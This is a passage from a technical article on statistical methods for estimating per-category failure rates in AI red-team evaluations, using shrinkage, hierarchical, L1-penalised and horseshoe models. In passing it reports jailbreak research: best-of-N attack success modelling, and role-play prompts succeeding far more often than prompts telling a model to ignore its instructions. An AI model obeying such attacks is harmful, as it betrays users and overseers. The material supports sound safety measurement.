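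The guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinkage can make the estimate of any one mean worse, depending on its true value. The result also depends on how the analyst codes the data. If 40% of sampled cars are foreign, shrinking that figure towards 27% lowers the estimated share of foreign cars. An analyst who recorded the 60% that are domestic would instead lower the estimated share of domestic cars, which contradicts the first result. The same problem can arise in a safety suite that mixes harmful requests, where the failure is an answer, with harmless ones, where the failure is a refusal. Shrinking both towards one common rate would assume that these failures are comparable.

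### From normal means to failure counts

The variance of a failure count depends on the rate itself, so the formula above does not apply directly. The usual replacement describes the spread of the true rates by a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its mean m and variance A are

m = α / (α + β) and A = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1)

After x_k failures in n_k attempts, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution for p_k, with parameters α + x_k and β + n_k − x_k. The mean of this distribution is the shrunken estimate:

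(x_k + α) / (n_k + α + β) = w_k (x_k / n_k) + (1 − w_k) m, with w_k = n_k / (n_k + α + β)

α + β therefore acts like a number of imaginary attempts that fail at the common rate m. The uniform prior of the previous section is the case α = β = 1. Here the other categories determine both the number of imaginary attempts and their failure rate.

Empirical Bayes needs estimates of m and A. The average of the direct estimates serves for m. For A, suppose that every category has n attempts. The direct estimates differ from each other because the true rates differ and because each estimate contains sampling noise, so

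Var(x/n) = A + (average of p(1 − p)) / n

The average of p² is m² + A, so the average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) − A. Substituting this gives

Var(x/n) = m(1 − m)/n + A(1 − 1/n)

and therefore

A = [Var(x/n) − m(1 − m)/n] / (1 − 1/n)

The analyst plugs in the observed variance of the direct estimates and the observed mean, and replaces a negative result with zero. Then α + β = m(1 − m)/A − 1.

The formula has a simple interpretation. Two attempts in the same category both fail with probability p_k², so the share of such pairs in which both attempts fail, averaged over categories, estimates the average of p². Subtracting m² leaves A. (With one attempt per category there are no pairs, and the formula breaks down.)

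*Optimal shrinkage estimation of mean parameters in family of distributions* (Xie, Kou and Brown, 2016) compares several ways of choosing the strength of this shrinkage. One is the moment method above, but the formula printed there equals α + β + 1, so subtracting 1 gives the correct value. Another is maximum likelihood, which picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable and is easy to use with unequal numbers of attempts.

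Their own proposal does not assume a beta distribution. It uses the data alone to compute an unbiased estimate of the average squared error for each combination of strength and target, then picks the combination with the lowest estimate. As the number of categories grows, no other choice does better, provided that every category has at least two attempts. If all categories have the same number of attempts, the proposal gives the same weight as the moment formula, A / Var(x/n). The true rates in the running example take only two values and are far from a beta distribution, but this weight is still the best one for any rule that moves every estimate the same fraction of the way to the target.

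### Ten attempts in each of forty categories

In the running example, m = 0.048 and A = 0.007056, so

α + β = 0.045696 / 0.007056 − 1 = 5.48

which splits into α = 0.26 and β = 5.21. At ten attempts per category, the weight on the data is 10 / 15.48 = 0.65. The average squared error is the squared weight times the average sampling variance, plus the squared remainder times A:

0.65² × 0.00386 + 0.35² × 0.00706 = 0.0025

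The direct estimates have an average squared error of 0.0039, and shrinkage removes about 35% of it. Direct estimates would need 15.48 attempts per category to be as accurate, so shrinkage is equivalent to 5.48 extra attempts in each category, or about 219 for the whole suite. This gain in attempts is the same for any n, so it helps a lot at n = 3, where it cuts the error from 0.0129 to 0.0046, and makes almost no difference at n = 1,000.

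A category with no failures in ten attempts gets an estimate of 0.26 / 15.48 = 1.7%, and one with three failures gets 3.26 / 15.48 = 21%. The first figure is much more believable than the direct estimate of 0%. The second is too low if the category is one of the four with a 30% rate. Over many repetitions, the estimate for such a category would average 21%, or about 14% with only three attempts per category.

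Even so, the squared error falls in both kinds of category. It drops from 0.00196 to 0.00092 in the safe categories and from 0.021 to 0.0167 in the dangerous ones, because the reduction in variance outweighs a bias of nine points. But part of the remaining error in the dangerous categories is now systematic. If we repeated the exercise many times, with ten new attempts per category and shrinkage each time, the average estimate would still be below the true rate of 30%.

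These figures use the true m and A, which the testers would have to estimate. The estimate of A has a standard error of about 0.004, more than half of A, because it depends almost entirely on how many failures happen to occur in four categories. The average error is not very sensitive to the weight, though. If the estimate of A were one standard error too low, the weight would be about 0.44, and using that weight throughout would give an average squared error of 0.0030. If it were one standard error too high, the weight would be 0.74 and the error 0.0026. Both errors are well below 0.0039.

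### Why the guarantee does not carry over

For normal means, shrinkage gives a lower expected error than separate estimates, whatever the true means are. Gutmann's *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* (1982) shows that this cannot happen when an experiment has only finitely many possible outcomes. The theorem applies to forty categories with ten attempts each, because each category can produce only eleven different counts. Vassend and colleagues likewise state that shrinkage can have the lower expected error for all true values only if the number of possible values is infinite.

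For failure rates, there is a direct argument that assumes independent attempts, a fixed number of attempts in each category, squared error as the measure, and true rates anywhere from 0% to 100%. Suppose some rule is never worse than the direct estimates.

- If every true rate is 0% or 100%, the direct estimates are always exactly right. The rule must therefore agree with them whenever each category shows either no failures or nothing but failures.
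- Now let one rate p vary while the others stay at 0% or 100%. Average the expected error over p, giving each value the weight 1 / [p(1 − p)]. For every result that the first step left open, with x failures in n attempts, the estimate that minimises this average is exactly x/n. The rule must agree with the direct estimates here too.
- Letting two rates vary, then three, and so on up to K extends the agreement to every possible result.

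Any rule that is never worse than the direct estimates is therefore identical to them. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, recalls that a rule is admissible if it is the only optimal rule under some proper prior. The beta-binomial estimate with fixed α and β is such a rule, so the direct estimates do not beat it everywhere either. Which of the two is better depends on the true rates.

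The limit on the number of outcomes matters. Xie and colleagues note that Stein's effect does exist for Poisson counts, which have no upper limit. Outside knowledge about the rates also matters. If testers knew for certain that no rate exceeded 50%, they could improve on the direct estimates by lowering any estimate above 50% to 50%. Sackrowitz and Strawderman (1974), in *On the Admissibility of the M.L.E. for Ordered Binomial Parameters*, studied rates whose order is known in advance. Apart from two special cases, the maximum-likelihood estimates that respect the order are inadmissible once the total number of attempts reaches seven.

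With the same α = 0.26 and β = 5.21 and ten attempts per category, shrinkage makes the estimate worse for any category whose true rate is above about 38% or below about 0.4%. For example, a category with a true rate of 60% gets an average estimate of 40%, and its expected squared error is 0.048, twice that of the direct estimate. If every category in a suite had a true rate in those ranges, direct estimates would be more accurate, although an empirical Bayes method would also choose different parameters for a suite with so different a spread.

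### Who wants an average gain

A natural reply is that most users care about average accuracy. They don't need a rule that is most accurate for every conceivable set of forty failure rates, and a team planning repairs across forty categories wants the whole set of estimates to be as accurate as possible. Vassend and colleagues contrast Ms. Multi-Tasker, who wants the lowest total error over several problems, with Mr. One-at-a-Timer, who cares about each problem for its own sake. Given the same evidence, only Ms. Multi-Tasker should shrink her estimates. They conclude that the choice between the two goals is practical and that the data cannot settle it.

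For failure rates, this reply seems right but incomplete. A developer tracking a model's overall safety profile resembles Ms. Multi-Tasker, but a specialist who must decide whether the model is safe to release to biology laboratories does not, because a better estimate for fraud does not make up for a worse one for pathogens. Fogliato and colleagues similarly warn, about their own method, that analysts interested in only some of the groups should not choose an estimator by its average error over all of them.

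The conflict disappears when shrinkage improves every estimate, as it does in the running example. Vassend and colleagues argue that this happens when the true values are close enough together, and that background knowledge can sometimes establish beforehand that they are. If a team already knows that one category is exceptional, perhaps because developers deliberately left it out of the safety training, it can exclude that category from the shrinkage and report its direct estimate. The team has to decide this before looking at the results, because exempting whichever categories produced the most failures would bring back the noise that shrinkage is meant to remove. Efron and Morris also proposed compromise estimators, which limit how much accuracy any single estimate can lose while keeping much of the total gain.

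### When the estimated variance is zero

The general shrinkage formula gives category k the weight A / (A + sampling variance of category k). In a paper presented to the American Statistical Association in 1982, Morris treated these variances as known to focus on the main issues, and noted that in practice analysts would usually have to estimate them. For failure rates, the obvious estimate is the plug-in variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ = x/n. Fogliato and colleagues use it for accuracy scores.

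If a category shows no failures, its plug-in variance is zero, as in the Wald interval, so its direct estimate gets a weight of 1 and stays at 0%. With ten attempts per category, this happens to about 29 of the 36 safe categories. These categories most need shrinkage, because a failure rate of 0% is certainly wrong.

The plug-in variance does even more harm when a category has several failures. With three failures, the estimated variance is 0.021, more than five times the suite's average, so the formula pulls the estimate very hard towards 4.8%. The table shows each rule's estimates when the analyst knows the true m and A.

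| Failures in ten attempts | Direct estimate | Beta-binomial | Plug-in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 14.6% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 21.1% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 34.0% | 14.7% |

With the plug-in variance, the four dangerous categories have an average estimate of 11%. The next table gives the expected squared errors.

| Rule, at ten attempts | 2% categories | 30% categories | Average over all forty |
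|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.0020 | 0.0210 | 0.0039 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.0009 | 0.0167 | 0.0025 |
| Plug-in variance | 0.0009 | 0.0372 | 0.0045 |

The plug-in rule is worse than no shrinkage, even though it uses the correct mean and between-category variance. Its error in the dangerous categories is nearly twice that of the direct estimates. This happens because, when failure rates are small, a high observed rate goes with a high estimated variance. If a category shows many failures, whether by chance or because its true rate is high, the formula gives less weight to its observed rate.

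The simplest remedy is the beta-binomial weight, n / (n + α + β), which depends on the number of attempts and not on their outcomes. Analysts who prefer the general formula can replace each plug-in variance with a pooled one, m(1 − m)/n, where m is the overall failure rate. In the running example, this gives every category a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.65, a harmless difference. Adding an imaginary failure and an imaginary success before calculating each variance removes the zero variances but does not help the dangerous categories, because three failures in ten would still give an estimate of about 11%. A logistic model also avoids the problem because it uses the probability of the observed counts and needs no separate variance for each category.

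### Evidence from language models

All the gains so far come from an invented suite. Fogliato and colleagues tested shrinkage on real language models in 2024, using accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead of failures under attack. They ran four small open models, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B, on a dozen datasets and divided each dataset by topic or task into anywhere from 40 to more than 200 groups. They drew a small sample of questions from each dataset, estimated each group's accuracy, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full dataset, repeating this 1,000 times.

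The study compared the direct estimate with two alternatives. The first was a regression that predicted a group's accuracy from the text of its questions, the model's confidence and the identity of the model and task. The second was an empirical Bayes estimate, which shrank each direct estimate towards the regression's prediction instead of towards one common rate. The two targets were similar because the predictions differed between models but hardly varied between tasks for the same model.

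On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had 20% lower squared error than the regression and 30% lower than the direct estimates. In a separate experiment, every group had the same number of questions. The table gives the median ratios over the datasets and the theoretical ratio for the running example, which equals the weight on the data.

| Questions or attempts per group | Regression / direct | Empirical Bayes / direct | Running example |
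|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The regression does not improve as a group's own sample grows, so by 50 questions it is much worse than the direct estimate. Empirical Bayes still has a modest advantage there. (The rows are not strictly comparable, because the experiment dropped groups with fewer than four times the required number of questions, so larger samples left fewer groups.)

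Empirical Bayes did not always reduce error. On BIG-bench tasks that required an exact answer, its error was 60% higher than that of the direct estimates, which were already very precise. On two tabular datasets with fewer than ten groups, it beat the direct estimates but lost to the regression, and the researchers suspect that A was poorly estimated from so few groups. Evaluating one model at a time, as a red team often does, reduced the benefit only slightly.

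How far these results apply to red teaming depends on the failure rates. For accuracies between 30% and 70%, p(1 − p) ranges only from 0.21 to 0.25, so using the plug-in variance does little harm. For failure rates between 2% and 30%, p(1 − p) varies by a factor of more than ten. The experiments therefore support shrinkage in general, but a safety team that copied the procedure exactly could be using the harmful version in the tables above.

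### Hierarchical models

More recent work mostly fits a single statistical model to all the outcomes instead of first estimating A and then shrinking. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present such a framework, with software, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. It is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each, where they consider conventional tests unreliable.

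The basic model gives each category its own log-odds of failure, the sum of a common value and a departure from it. The model assumes the departures come from a normal distribution and estimates its variance along with the other parameters. The fewer attempts a category has, the more the model pulls its estimate from its own data towards the common value. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The model can have several levels, with repeated attempts grouped by prompt, prompts by subcategory and subcategories by broad kind of harm. It then pulls a subcategory's estimate first towards those of closely related subcategories, and no longer treats correlated attempts on one prompt as independent evidence about the category.

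Shrinkage has a different effect on the log-odds scale, where halfway between 2% and 30% is 8.6%, compared with 16% on the ordinary scale. A hierarchical logistic model and a beta-binomial model can therefore give noticeably different estimates for a dangerous category with few attempts, even when both fit the counts reasonably well. The framework also takes more work to use, because users must choose prior distributions, run a simulation to fit the model and check that it has converged. Luettgau and colleagues rate the difficulty of these checks as high.

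Keller and colleagues apply a related method, the generalised linear mixed model, in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They analysed 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, treating each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026), the method's accuracy estimates were close to simple averages and its confidence intervals were narrower, but it required more assumptions about the data. This supports partial pooling as an efficient way to measure overall accuracy. Keller and colleagues did not test whether pooling lowers the error of many separate rates, which was the question Fogliato and colleagues addressed.

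The mixed model also splits the variation in results into a part between questions and a part within them. Models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to any given question were more consistent, but the questions differed more from one another. A red team could use the same split to estimate ρ, the correlation between repeated attempts on one prompt, and from that the effective number of attempts.

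### A beta distribution for jailbreaks

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method that gives each harmful request its own probability of success per attempt and assumes that these probabilities follow a beta distribution. SABER models individual requests rather than categories of harm, and aims to predict how many requests an attacker could get through with many tries.

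SABER fits α and β by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each request. Fitting a beta distribution directly to the observed success rates would be simpler, but it would treat those rates as exact and so count sampling noise as real differences between requests. The moment formula for A avoids this error by subtracting m(1 − m)/n. In a simulation with 159 requests, ten attempts per request gave clearly better estimates of α and β than five did, and fifty did almost as well as a thousand.

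If an attacker makes N attempts on each request, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is, for large N, approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. A small α means that many requests are very hard to get through, so the share rises slowly. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the text of a request was less successful than a competitor on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. With 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 1.25.)

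This use of the beta distribution depends much more on its exact shape than shrinkage does. A beta distribution with the mean and variance of the running example implies that about a quarter of the categories would have no failures in 1,000 attempts. In reality, a category with a 2% rate would produce about 20 failures, and practically no category would have none. The distribution is therefore badly wrong about the safest categories, even though it works well for shrinking the forty estimates. Feng and colleagues check how well the beta distribution fits their data. Their preferred version of the method also starts from the success rate observed after the attempts already made, which limits the error if the fit is imperfect.

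The shape of the spread matters for shrinkage too, though less. The beta-binomial rule moves every direct estimate by the same fraction of its distance from the common rate. Suppose the testers knew that every rate was either 2% or 30%, and that a tenth of the categories had the higher one. Bayes' rule would give estimates of 2.1% after no failures in ten attempts, 4.1% after one, 20% after two and 29% after three. The average squared error would be 0.0018 instead of the beta-binomial rule's 0.0025, and a category with three failures would keep almost all of its direct estimate of 30%. To get closer to the lower error, testers who don't know the two rates need a rule that moves direct estimates near the common rate almost all the way to it and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged.

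## Penalising departures from the common rate with an L1 penalty

One way to treat categories near the common rate differently from distant ones is to assume that most categories have exactly the same failure rate and a few depart from it. An L1 penalty on the departures builds this sparsity assumption into the fit. In the running example, it gives nearly all the safe categories the same estimated rate. But it also subtracts a fixed number of failures from every category it separates from them, which is a large reduction when each category has only ten attempts.

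### How the penalty subtracts failures

As in the hierarchical model of the previous section, the log-odds of failure in category k is a common value μ plus a departure β_k:

logit p_k = μ + β_k, where logit p = log[p / (1 − p)]

A category with β_k = 0 has the common rate, written p0. The analyst chooses μ and the departures to minimise

−Σ [x_k log p_k + (n_k − x_k) log(1 − p_k)] + λ Σ |β_k|

Suppose category k starts at the common rate. A small increase in β_k improves the fit at the rate x_k − n_k p_k, which is the observed failures minus the fitted ones, and raises the penalty at the rate λ. An upward departure therefore pays only if x_k − n_k p0 is greater than λ. The fitted rate then rises until the gain and the cost are equal, at x_k − n_k p_k = λ, which gives

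p_k = (x_k − λ) / n_k

For a downward departure, the same argument gives the estimate (x_k + λ) / n_k. A category's estimate is exactly p0 unless |x_k − n_k p0| > λ.

So λ is measured in failures, even though the penalty applies to log-odds. If a category's estimate is above the common rate, its fitted number of failures is λ below the observed number, whether that was three or three hundred. Its estimated failure rate is therefore λ / n_k closer to the common rate than its observed rate is, which is the constant step that Tibshirani described for the lasso.

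The subtracted failures reappear elsewhere. Because μ carries no penalty, the best fit makes the total of fitted failures equal the total observed, and so

p0 = [failures in the categories that stay + λ (U − D)] / attempts in the categories that stay

where U categories depart upwards and D downwards. Each dangerous category that the penalty picks out therefore raises the estimate for all the categories left behind.

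### Ten attempts per category

With λ = 1.8 and ten attempts per category, a category with two failures stays at the common rate p0 if p0 is at least 2%, and a category with three failures departs. In the running example, p0 is typically about 3.7%. The categories that stay have a pooled failure rate of 2.5%, and the failures subtracted from departing categories add the other 1.2 points. A category with no failures would depart downwards only if p0 exceeded 18%, so no category can do so here.

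A safe category has three or more failures less than one time in a thousand, so false separations are rare. But a category with a 30% failure rate has two or fewer failures 38% of the time, and its estimate is then 3.7%, the same as for the safe categories. All four dangerous categories separate in only about one exercise in seven. A dangerous category that separates with three failures in ten attempts gets an estimate of (3 − 1.8) / 10 = 12%.

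The table compares this with the beta-binomial estimate and with the two-group estimate, which is the rule from the end of the previous section that uses the true rates. The last column keeps the L1 penalty's selection but refits the rates without a penalty. (Both L1 columns hold the common rate at its typical value. Its variation between exercises would add slightly to the errors.)

| Failures in ten attempts | Direct | Beta-binomial | Two-group | L1, λ = 1.8 | L1, then refit |
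|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.2% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 14.6% | 20% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 21.1% | 29% | 12% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 34.0% | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Average squared error | 0.0039 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.0040 | 0.0041 |

With this λ, the L1 penalty is no more accurate overall than the direct estimate, which uses no penalty, even though the suite satisfies the sparsity assumption perfectly. The penalty reduces the squared error in the safe categories from 0.0020 to about 0.0003, but raises it in the dangerous categories from 0.021 to 0.038, which cancels the gain.

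### Fewer attempts, and many more

At n = 3 and the same λ, a category typically needs two failures for its estimate to separate from the common rate. Only 22% of dangerous categories have at least two, and those with exactly two get an estimate of 6.7%, barely above the common rate. With a smaller λ, one failure would be enough. On average, this would flag 2.6 of the four dangerous categories (66%) and 2.1 of the 36 safe ones, so nearly half of the flagged categories would be safe.

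At n = 1, each category's count is zero or one. All the categories that failed have the same data, so the fit separates all of them from the common rate if λ is less than 1 − p0, and none of them otherwise. On average 1.9 categories fail, of which 0.7 are safe, and no value of λ separates the unsafe ones without also separating the safe ones.

With a thousand attempts per category, λ = 1.8 is far too small to hold the safe categories together. Their failure counts have a standard deviation of 4.4, and nearly three quarters of them would depart from the common rate by chance. Raising λ to 12 keeps almost all of them in place. The penalty then lowers a 30% estimate by 12/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. This is a minor distortion in practice, but it is nearly as large as the estimate's own standard error of 1.4 points. (In the portfolio problem of Kondor and colleagues, by contrast, the penalty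 has no effect at all while data are plentiful.)

When categories have unequal numbers of attempts, a single λ, fixed as a number of failures, is too weak for large categories and too strong for small ones. The noise in a count grows with the square root of the number of attempts, n_k, so the natural correction is to multiply the penalty on β_k by √n_k.

### Refitting the separated categories

In the L1 penalty, λ controls both which categories are separated from the common rate and how much their estimates are shrunk toward it. A λ large enough to prevent false separations therefore also biases the estimates for the separated categories, which matter most. The simplest remedy is to keep the selection and refit, using the direct estimate for each separated category and the pooled rate for the others.

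*The Risk of Machine Learning* (Abadie and Kasy, 2017) calls a rule of this kind pretesting. It removes the penalty's bias but leaves another, because a dangerous category separates from the common rate only if it happens to show at least three failures. For the categories that separate, the direct estimates average 39% and the L1 estimates average 21%, while the true rate is 30%. Refitting therefore overshoots by about as much as the penalty undershoots, so the last two columns of the table have almost equal errors.

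At n = 1,000, every dangerous category separates from the common rate and this selection effect disappears. Refitting then cuts the average squared error by more than 40% compared with direct estimates, because it estimates the safe categories' shared rate from their 36,000 combined attempts and loses no accuracy on the dangerous ones.

The debiased lasso, another correction from regression, adds back an estimate of the shrinkage the penalty introduced. It is useful when coefficients depend on each other. When each parameter has its own data, as in the basic problem of estimating many means, the correction restores the direct estimate.

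### Two-group priors

A two-group prior replaces the yes-or-no decision with a probability. It treats each category as either ordinary or exceptional, and averages the two estimates according to how well each explains the data. In the running example, the probability that a category is dangerous is 7% after one failure in ten attempts, 63% after two and 97% after three. The estimated failure rate after two failures is therefore about 20%, compared with 3.7% under the L1 penalty. A safety team would probably find the 63% more useful than either estimate, because they can use it to decide which categories deserve more attempts.

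Abadie and Kasy prove a related result for normally distributed measurements whose true values are zero with some probability and otherwise follow a normal distribution. The estimator with the lowest expected squared error never returns exactly zero, however sparse the true values are. Sparse true values are therefore not enough reason to set some estimates to zero, although exact zeros make a result easier to read and the lasso can still come close to the lowest error.

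The two-group figures depend on knowing both rates. Even if the testers knew which four categories were dangerous, the forty attempts in those categories would give the higher rate a standard error of seven percentage points. Assuming exactly two rates is also risky. If one category had a true failure rate of 60% and showed six failures in ten attempts, the estimate under this prior would still be 30%. A realistic version would spread the exceptional rates over a range and estimate that range along with the share of exceptional categories.

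One could also estimate the whole distribution of true values without assuming its shape. Abadie and Kasy tested such a method in simulations with 50, 200 and 1,000 means. With 1,000, it was usually the most accurate. With 50 or 200, it could be much worse than ridge or the lasso, especially when the true values were widely spread and few or none were zero. It did well when there were only a few distinct true values, as in the running example, but testers would not know beforehand whether that was the case.

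### Heavy-tailed priors

The Bayesian interpretation of L1 also shows why it keeps subtracting failures from categories that are obviously exceptional. Bhadra, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Lasso Meets Horseshoe*, explain that the L1 estimate is the most probable set of parameters under a Laplace prior, whose density falls off exponentially on either side of zero. The logarithm of that density falls in a straight line on each side, so each additional unit of departure adds the same penalty, however far the parameter has already moved. Under a prior with heavier tails, each further unit adds less as the parameter moves away from zero.

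The best-known example is the horseshoe, which gives each departure its own scale:

β_k ~ Normal(0, τ² s_k²), with s_k drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution

The half-Cauchy has such a heavy tail that a few s_k can be enormous. The global scale τ pulls all departures towards zero, but a large s_k weakens that pull on an individual departure. The prior shrinks a normal measurement with variance 1 by the fraction 1 / (1 + τ² s_k²). When τ = 1, the prior density of this fraction is high near 0 and near 1 and low in between, in the shape of a horseshoe. The prior therefore shrinks small measurements almost completely and very large ones hardly at all. *The Horseshoe+ Estimator of Ultra-Sparse Signals* (2015) describes the aim as reproducing the behaviour of a two-group prior with a single continuous distribution, which is easier to compute with when there are many parameters.

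The horseshoe shifts the difficulty to estimating τ. If an analyst estimates τ from the same data, the estimate can collapse to zero, which gives every category the common rate. *Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (Datta, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) shows that in a simpler model, with a normal prior and no individual scales, the estimated scale is zero exactly when the average squared measurement is no larger than the noise variance. The same condition makes the estimate of A negative in the moment formula. For the horseshoe, Bhadra and colleagues recommend either averaging over a prior on τ or restricting the estimate to between 1/K and 1, so with forty categories the lower limit is 0.025.

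Most of this theory is about normally distributed measurements. Failure counts from ten attempts are far from normal, and a category with no failures has a direct log-odds estimate of minus infinity. The argument for heavy-tailed priors probably still holds, because it depends on how the prior treats large departures, but the published error guarantees do not automatically apply to these counts.

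### What the theory of sparse means predicts

The normal version of the problem has K measurements X_k = θ_k + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ and most of the θ_k are zero. Minimising (X_k − θ_k)² + 2t |θ_k| gives the soft-thresholding rule:

estimate of θ_k = sign(X_k) × max(|X_k| − t, 0)

This is the same constant step as in the lasso. Hard thresholding also sets measurements smaller than t to zero but leaves the others unchanged, as refitting does.

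A standard choice for t is σ√(2 log K). When K is large, the largest of K noise terms is roughly this size, so few measurements without a real signal exceed it. For K = 40, the threshold is 2.72σ. In the running example at ten attempts, the count for a category at the overall failure rate of 4.8% has a standard deviation of 0.68. This gives a threshold of about 1.84, close to the λ of 1.8. At n = 1,000 and a common rate of about 2%, the same rule gives the λ of 12 used above.

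This threshold protects well against false signals, but it can be a poor choice for accuracy. Guo, Weng and Maleki (2022), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimaxity and higher-order asymptotics*, start from the classical result that soft and hard thresholding are both asymptotically minimax for sparse means, which means that no rule has a lower worst-case error to leading order. The result allows the nonzero means to be of any size. Guo and colleagues limit their average size instead, calculate the worst-case error more precisely, and find that the best rule depends on how the signals compare with the noise:

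- When signals are weak, linear shrinkage, which multiplies every measurement by the same factor, is optimal. Thresholding does worse even with the best possible threshold.
- At moderate strength, soft thresholding followed by linear shrinkage is nearly optimal. This corresponds to using an L1 and an L2 penalty together.
- When signals are strong, hard thresholding is best. Soft thresholding falls behind because its bias now dominates the error.

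Their simulations with 500 and 5,000 means followed the same order as the noise varied. Surprisingly, linear shrinkage does best when signals are weak, even though it sets nothing to zero and nearly all the true values are zero. A threshold low enough to catch weak signals also admits a lot of noise, and raising it enough to exclude the noise discards the signals too, whereas linear shrinkage keeps a little of each.

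Suppose that 36 of forty means are zero and the other four have the same size, measured in units of σ. The table gives the expected total squared error, which is 40 for the raw measurements.

| Rule | Four means of size 1 | Four means of size 3.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear shrinkage | 3.6 | 20 |
| Soft thresholding at 2.72 | 3.9 | 27 |
| Soft thresholding at its best threshold | 3.9 | 13 |
| Hard thresholding at 2.72 | 6.8 | 17 |

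With the larger signals, soft thresholding is the best rule in the table when its threshold is about 1.2 and the worst at the textbook 2.72. An analyst who compared only one of these versions with linear shrinkage could conclude that sparsity penalties are better or worse, depending on the threshold used.

The noise in a failure count depends on the rate, so failure counts do not fit neatly into one of the three regimes. At ten attempts, the 28-point gap between the two rates is 6.3 standard deviations of a safe category's direct estimate but only 1.9 of a dangerous one's. The signals are strong relative to the noise in safe categories, so false separations are easy to avoid, but they are modest relative to the noise in dangerous categories, which often look safe as a result.

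### Choosing λ

The next table repeats the calculation for the running example at ten attempts with other values of λ.

| λ | Failures needed to separate | Safe categories separated, of 36 | Dangerous categories missed, of 4 | Estimate after three failures | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 24% | 0.0026 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.0028 |
| 1.8 | 3 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 12% | 0.0040 |
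| 2.5 | 3 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 5% | 0.0052 |

The error is lowest at about λ = 0.6, where the L1 penalty is nearly as accurate as the beta-binomial estimate. But at that value any category with a single failure separates from the common rate, so the list of exceptional categories contains more safe ones than dangerous ones. A team that wants accurate rates should therefore use a small λ and ignore the selection. If it wants a short list instead, it should set λ according to how many false separations it can accept, and estimate the rates with another method. At λ = 1.0 the list is fairly good and the error only slightly higher, but nobody could identify that value without knowing the true rates.

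In practice, the analyst has to choose λ from the data. Abadie and Kasy show that, for large numbers of means, both Stein's unbiased risk estimate and cross-validation lead to almost the same error as the best possible λ. Stein's estimate is the same kind of error estimate that Xie and colleagues use, but it assumes normal noise, which cross-validation does not. In cross-validation, the analyst sets aside some attempts from every category, fits the model to the others, and picks the λ whose estimates best predict the outcomes set aside. This requires at least two attempts per category. Repeats and rewordings of one prompt should stay on the same side of the split, because fitting the model to near-copies of the test data would make its predictions look more accurate than they are.

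Cross-validation selects λ for predictive accuracy, so it tends to choose the small λ and the long list of departures. It is also noisy here, because the squared distance between an estimate and a single outcome includes the randomness of that outcome. This randomness averages 0.0386 in the running example, about fifteen times the error that the analyst is trying to minimise. Much of it cancels when the analyst compares two values of λ on the same outcomes. The rest depends mostly on the forty attempts in the four dangerous categories.

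Berk, Plan and Yılmaz (2018), in *Sensitivity of ℓ1 minimization to parameter choice*, study how a poorly chosen λ affects the worst-case error over sparse means as K grows and the number of nonzero means stays fixed. If the threshold is a fixed fraction below √(2 log K), in units of σ, the error grows as a power of K. If it is too high by some factor, the error grows at most with the square of that factor. This suggests that it is better to set λ too high than too low.

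That advice is wrong for a suite of forty categories. Berk and colleagues give an exact formula for the total error, in units of σ², when s means are nonzero and all of these are very large:

s(1 + t²) + 2(K − s)[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)]

where t is the threshold in units of σ, and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The first term is the noise and bias in the nonzero means, and the second is the noise that gets past the threshold elsewhere. With s = 4 and K = 40, the best threshold is about 1.1. Halving it raises the error by 44% and doubling it raises the error by 79%. With K = 100,000 and still only four nonzero means, halving the best threshold multiplies the error by more than forty, while doubling it multiplies the error by about three. The warning against too small a λ comes from problems where noise has many thousands of chances to pass for a signal.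 In a red-team suite with a few dozen categories, the bias on the dangerous ones is the larger risk.

Some programs take a cap on the sum of the absolute departures instead of a λ. Any solution for one λ is also the solution for some cap, but the matching cap changes with the noise in each dataset. Berk and colleagues prove that when noise is low, only a cap equal to the true sum gives the best error. With a smaller cap, the error relative to the noise grows without limit, and with a larger one, the penalty stops removing noise. A suite with a thousand attempts per category is close to this low-noise case, and its testers cannot know the true sum in advance, so the λ version is safer.

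## Regression on category, attack method and language together

The methods so far use only each attempt's category. A red-team log usually also records the attack method and the language, and both can greatly affect whether an attempt succeeds. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared six attack methods on four models. The odds of success were seven times as high for role-play as for prompts telling the model to ignore its instructions. If a category fails 30% of the time under role-play, a sevenfold drop in the odds brings the rate below 6%, so a tester who used only the weaker method would think the category nearly safe.

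A regression can correct for this because attempts in other categories show how much weaker the method is. The usual model adds up effects on the log-odds scale:

logit(probability of failure) = μ + category effect + method effect + language effect

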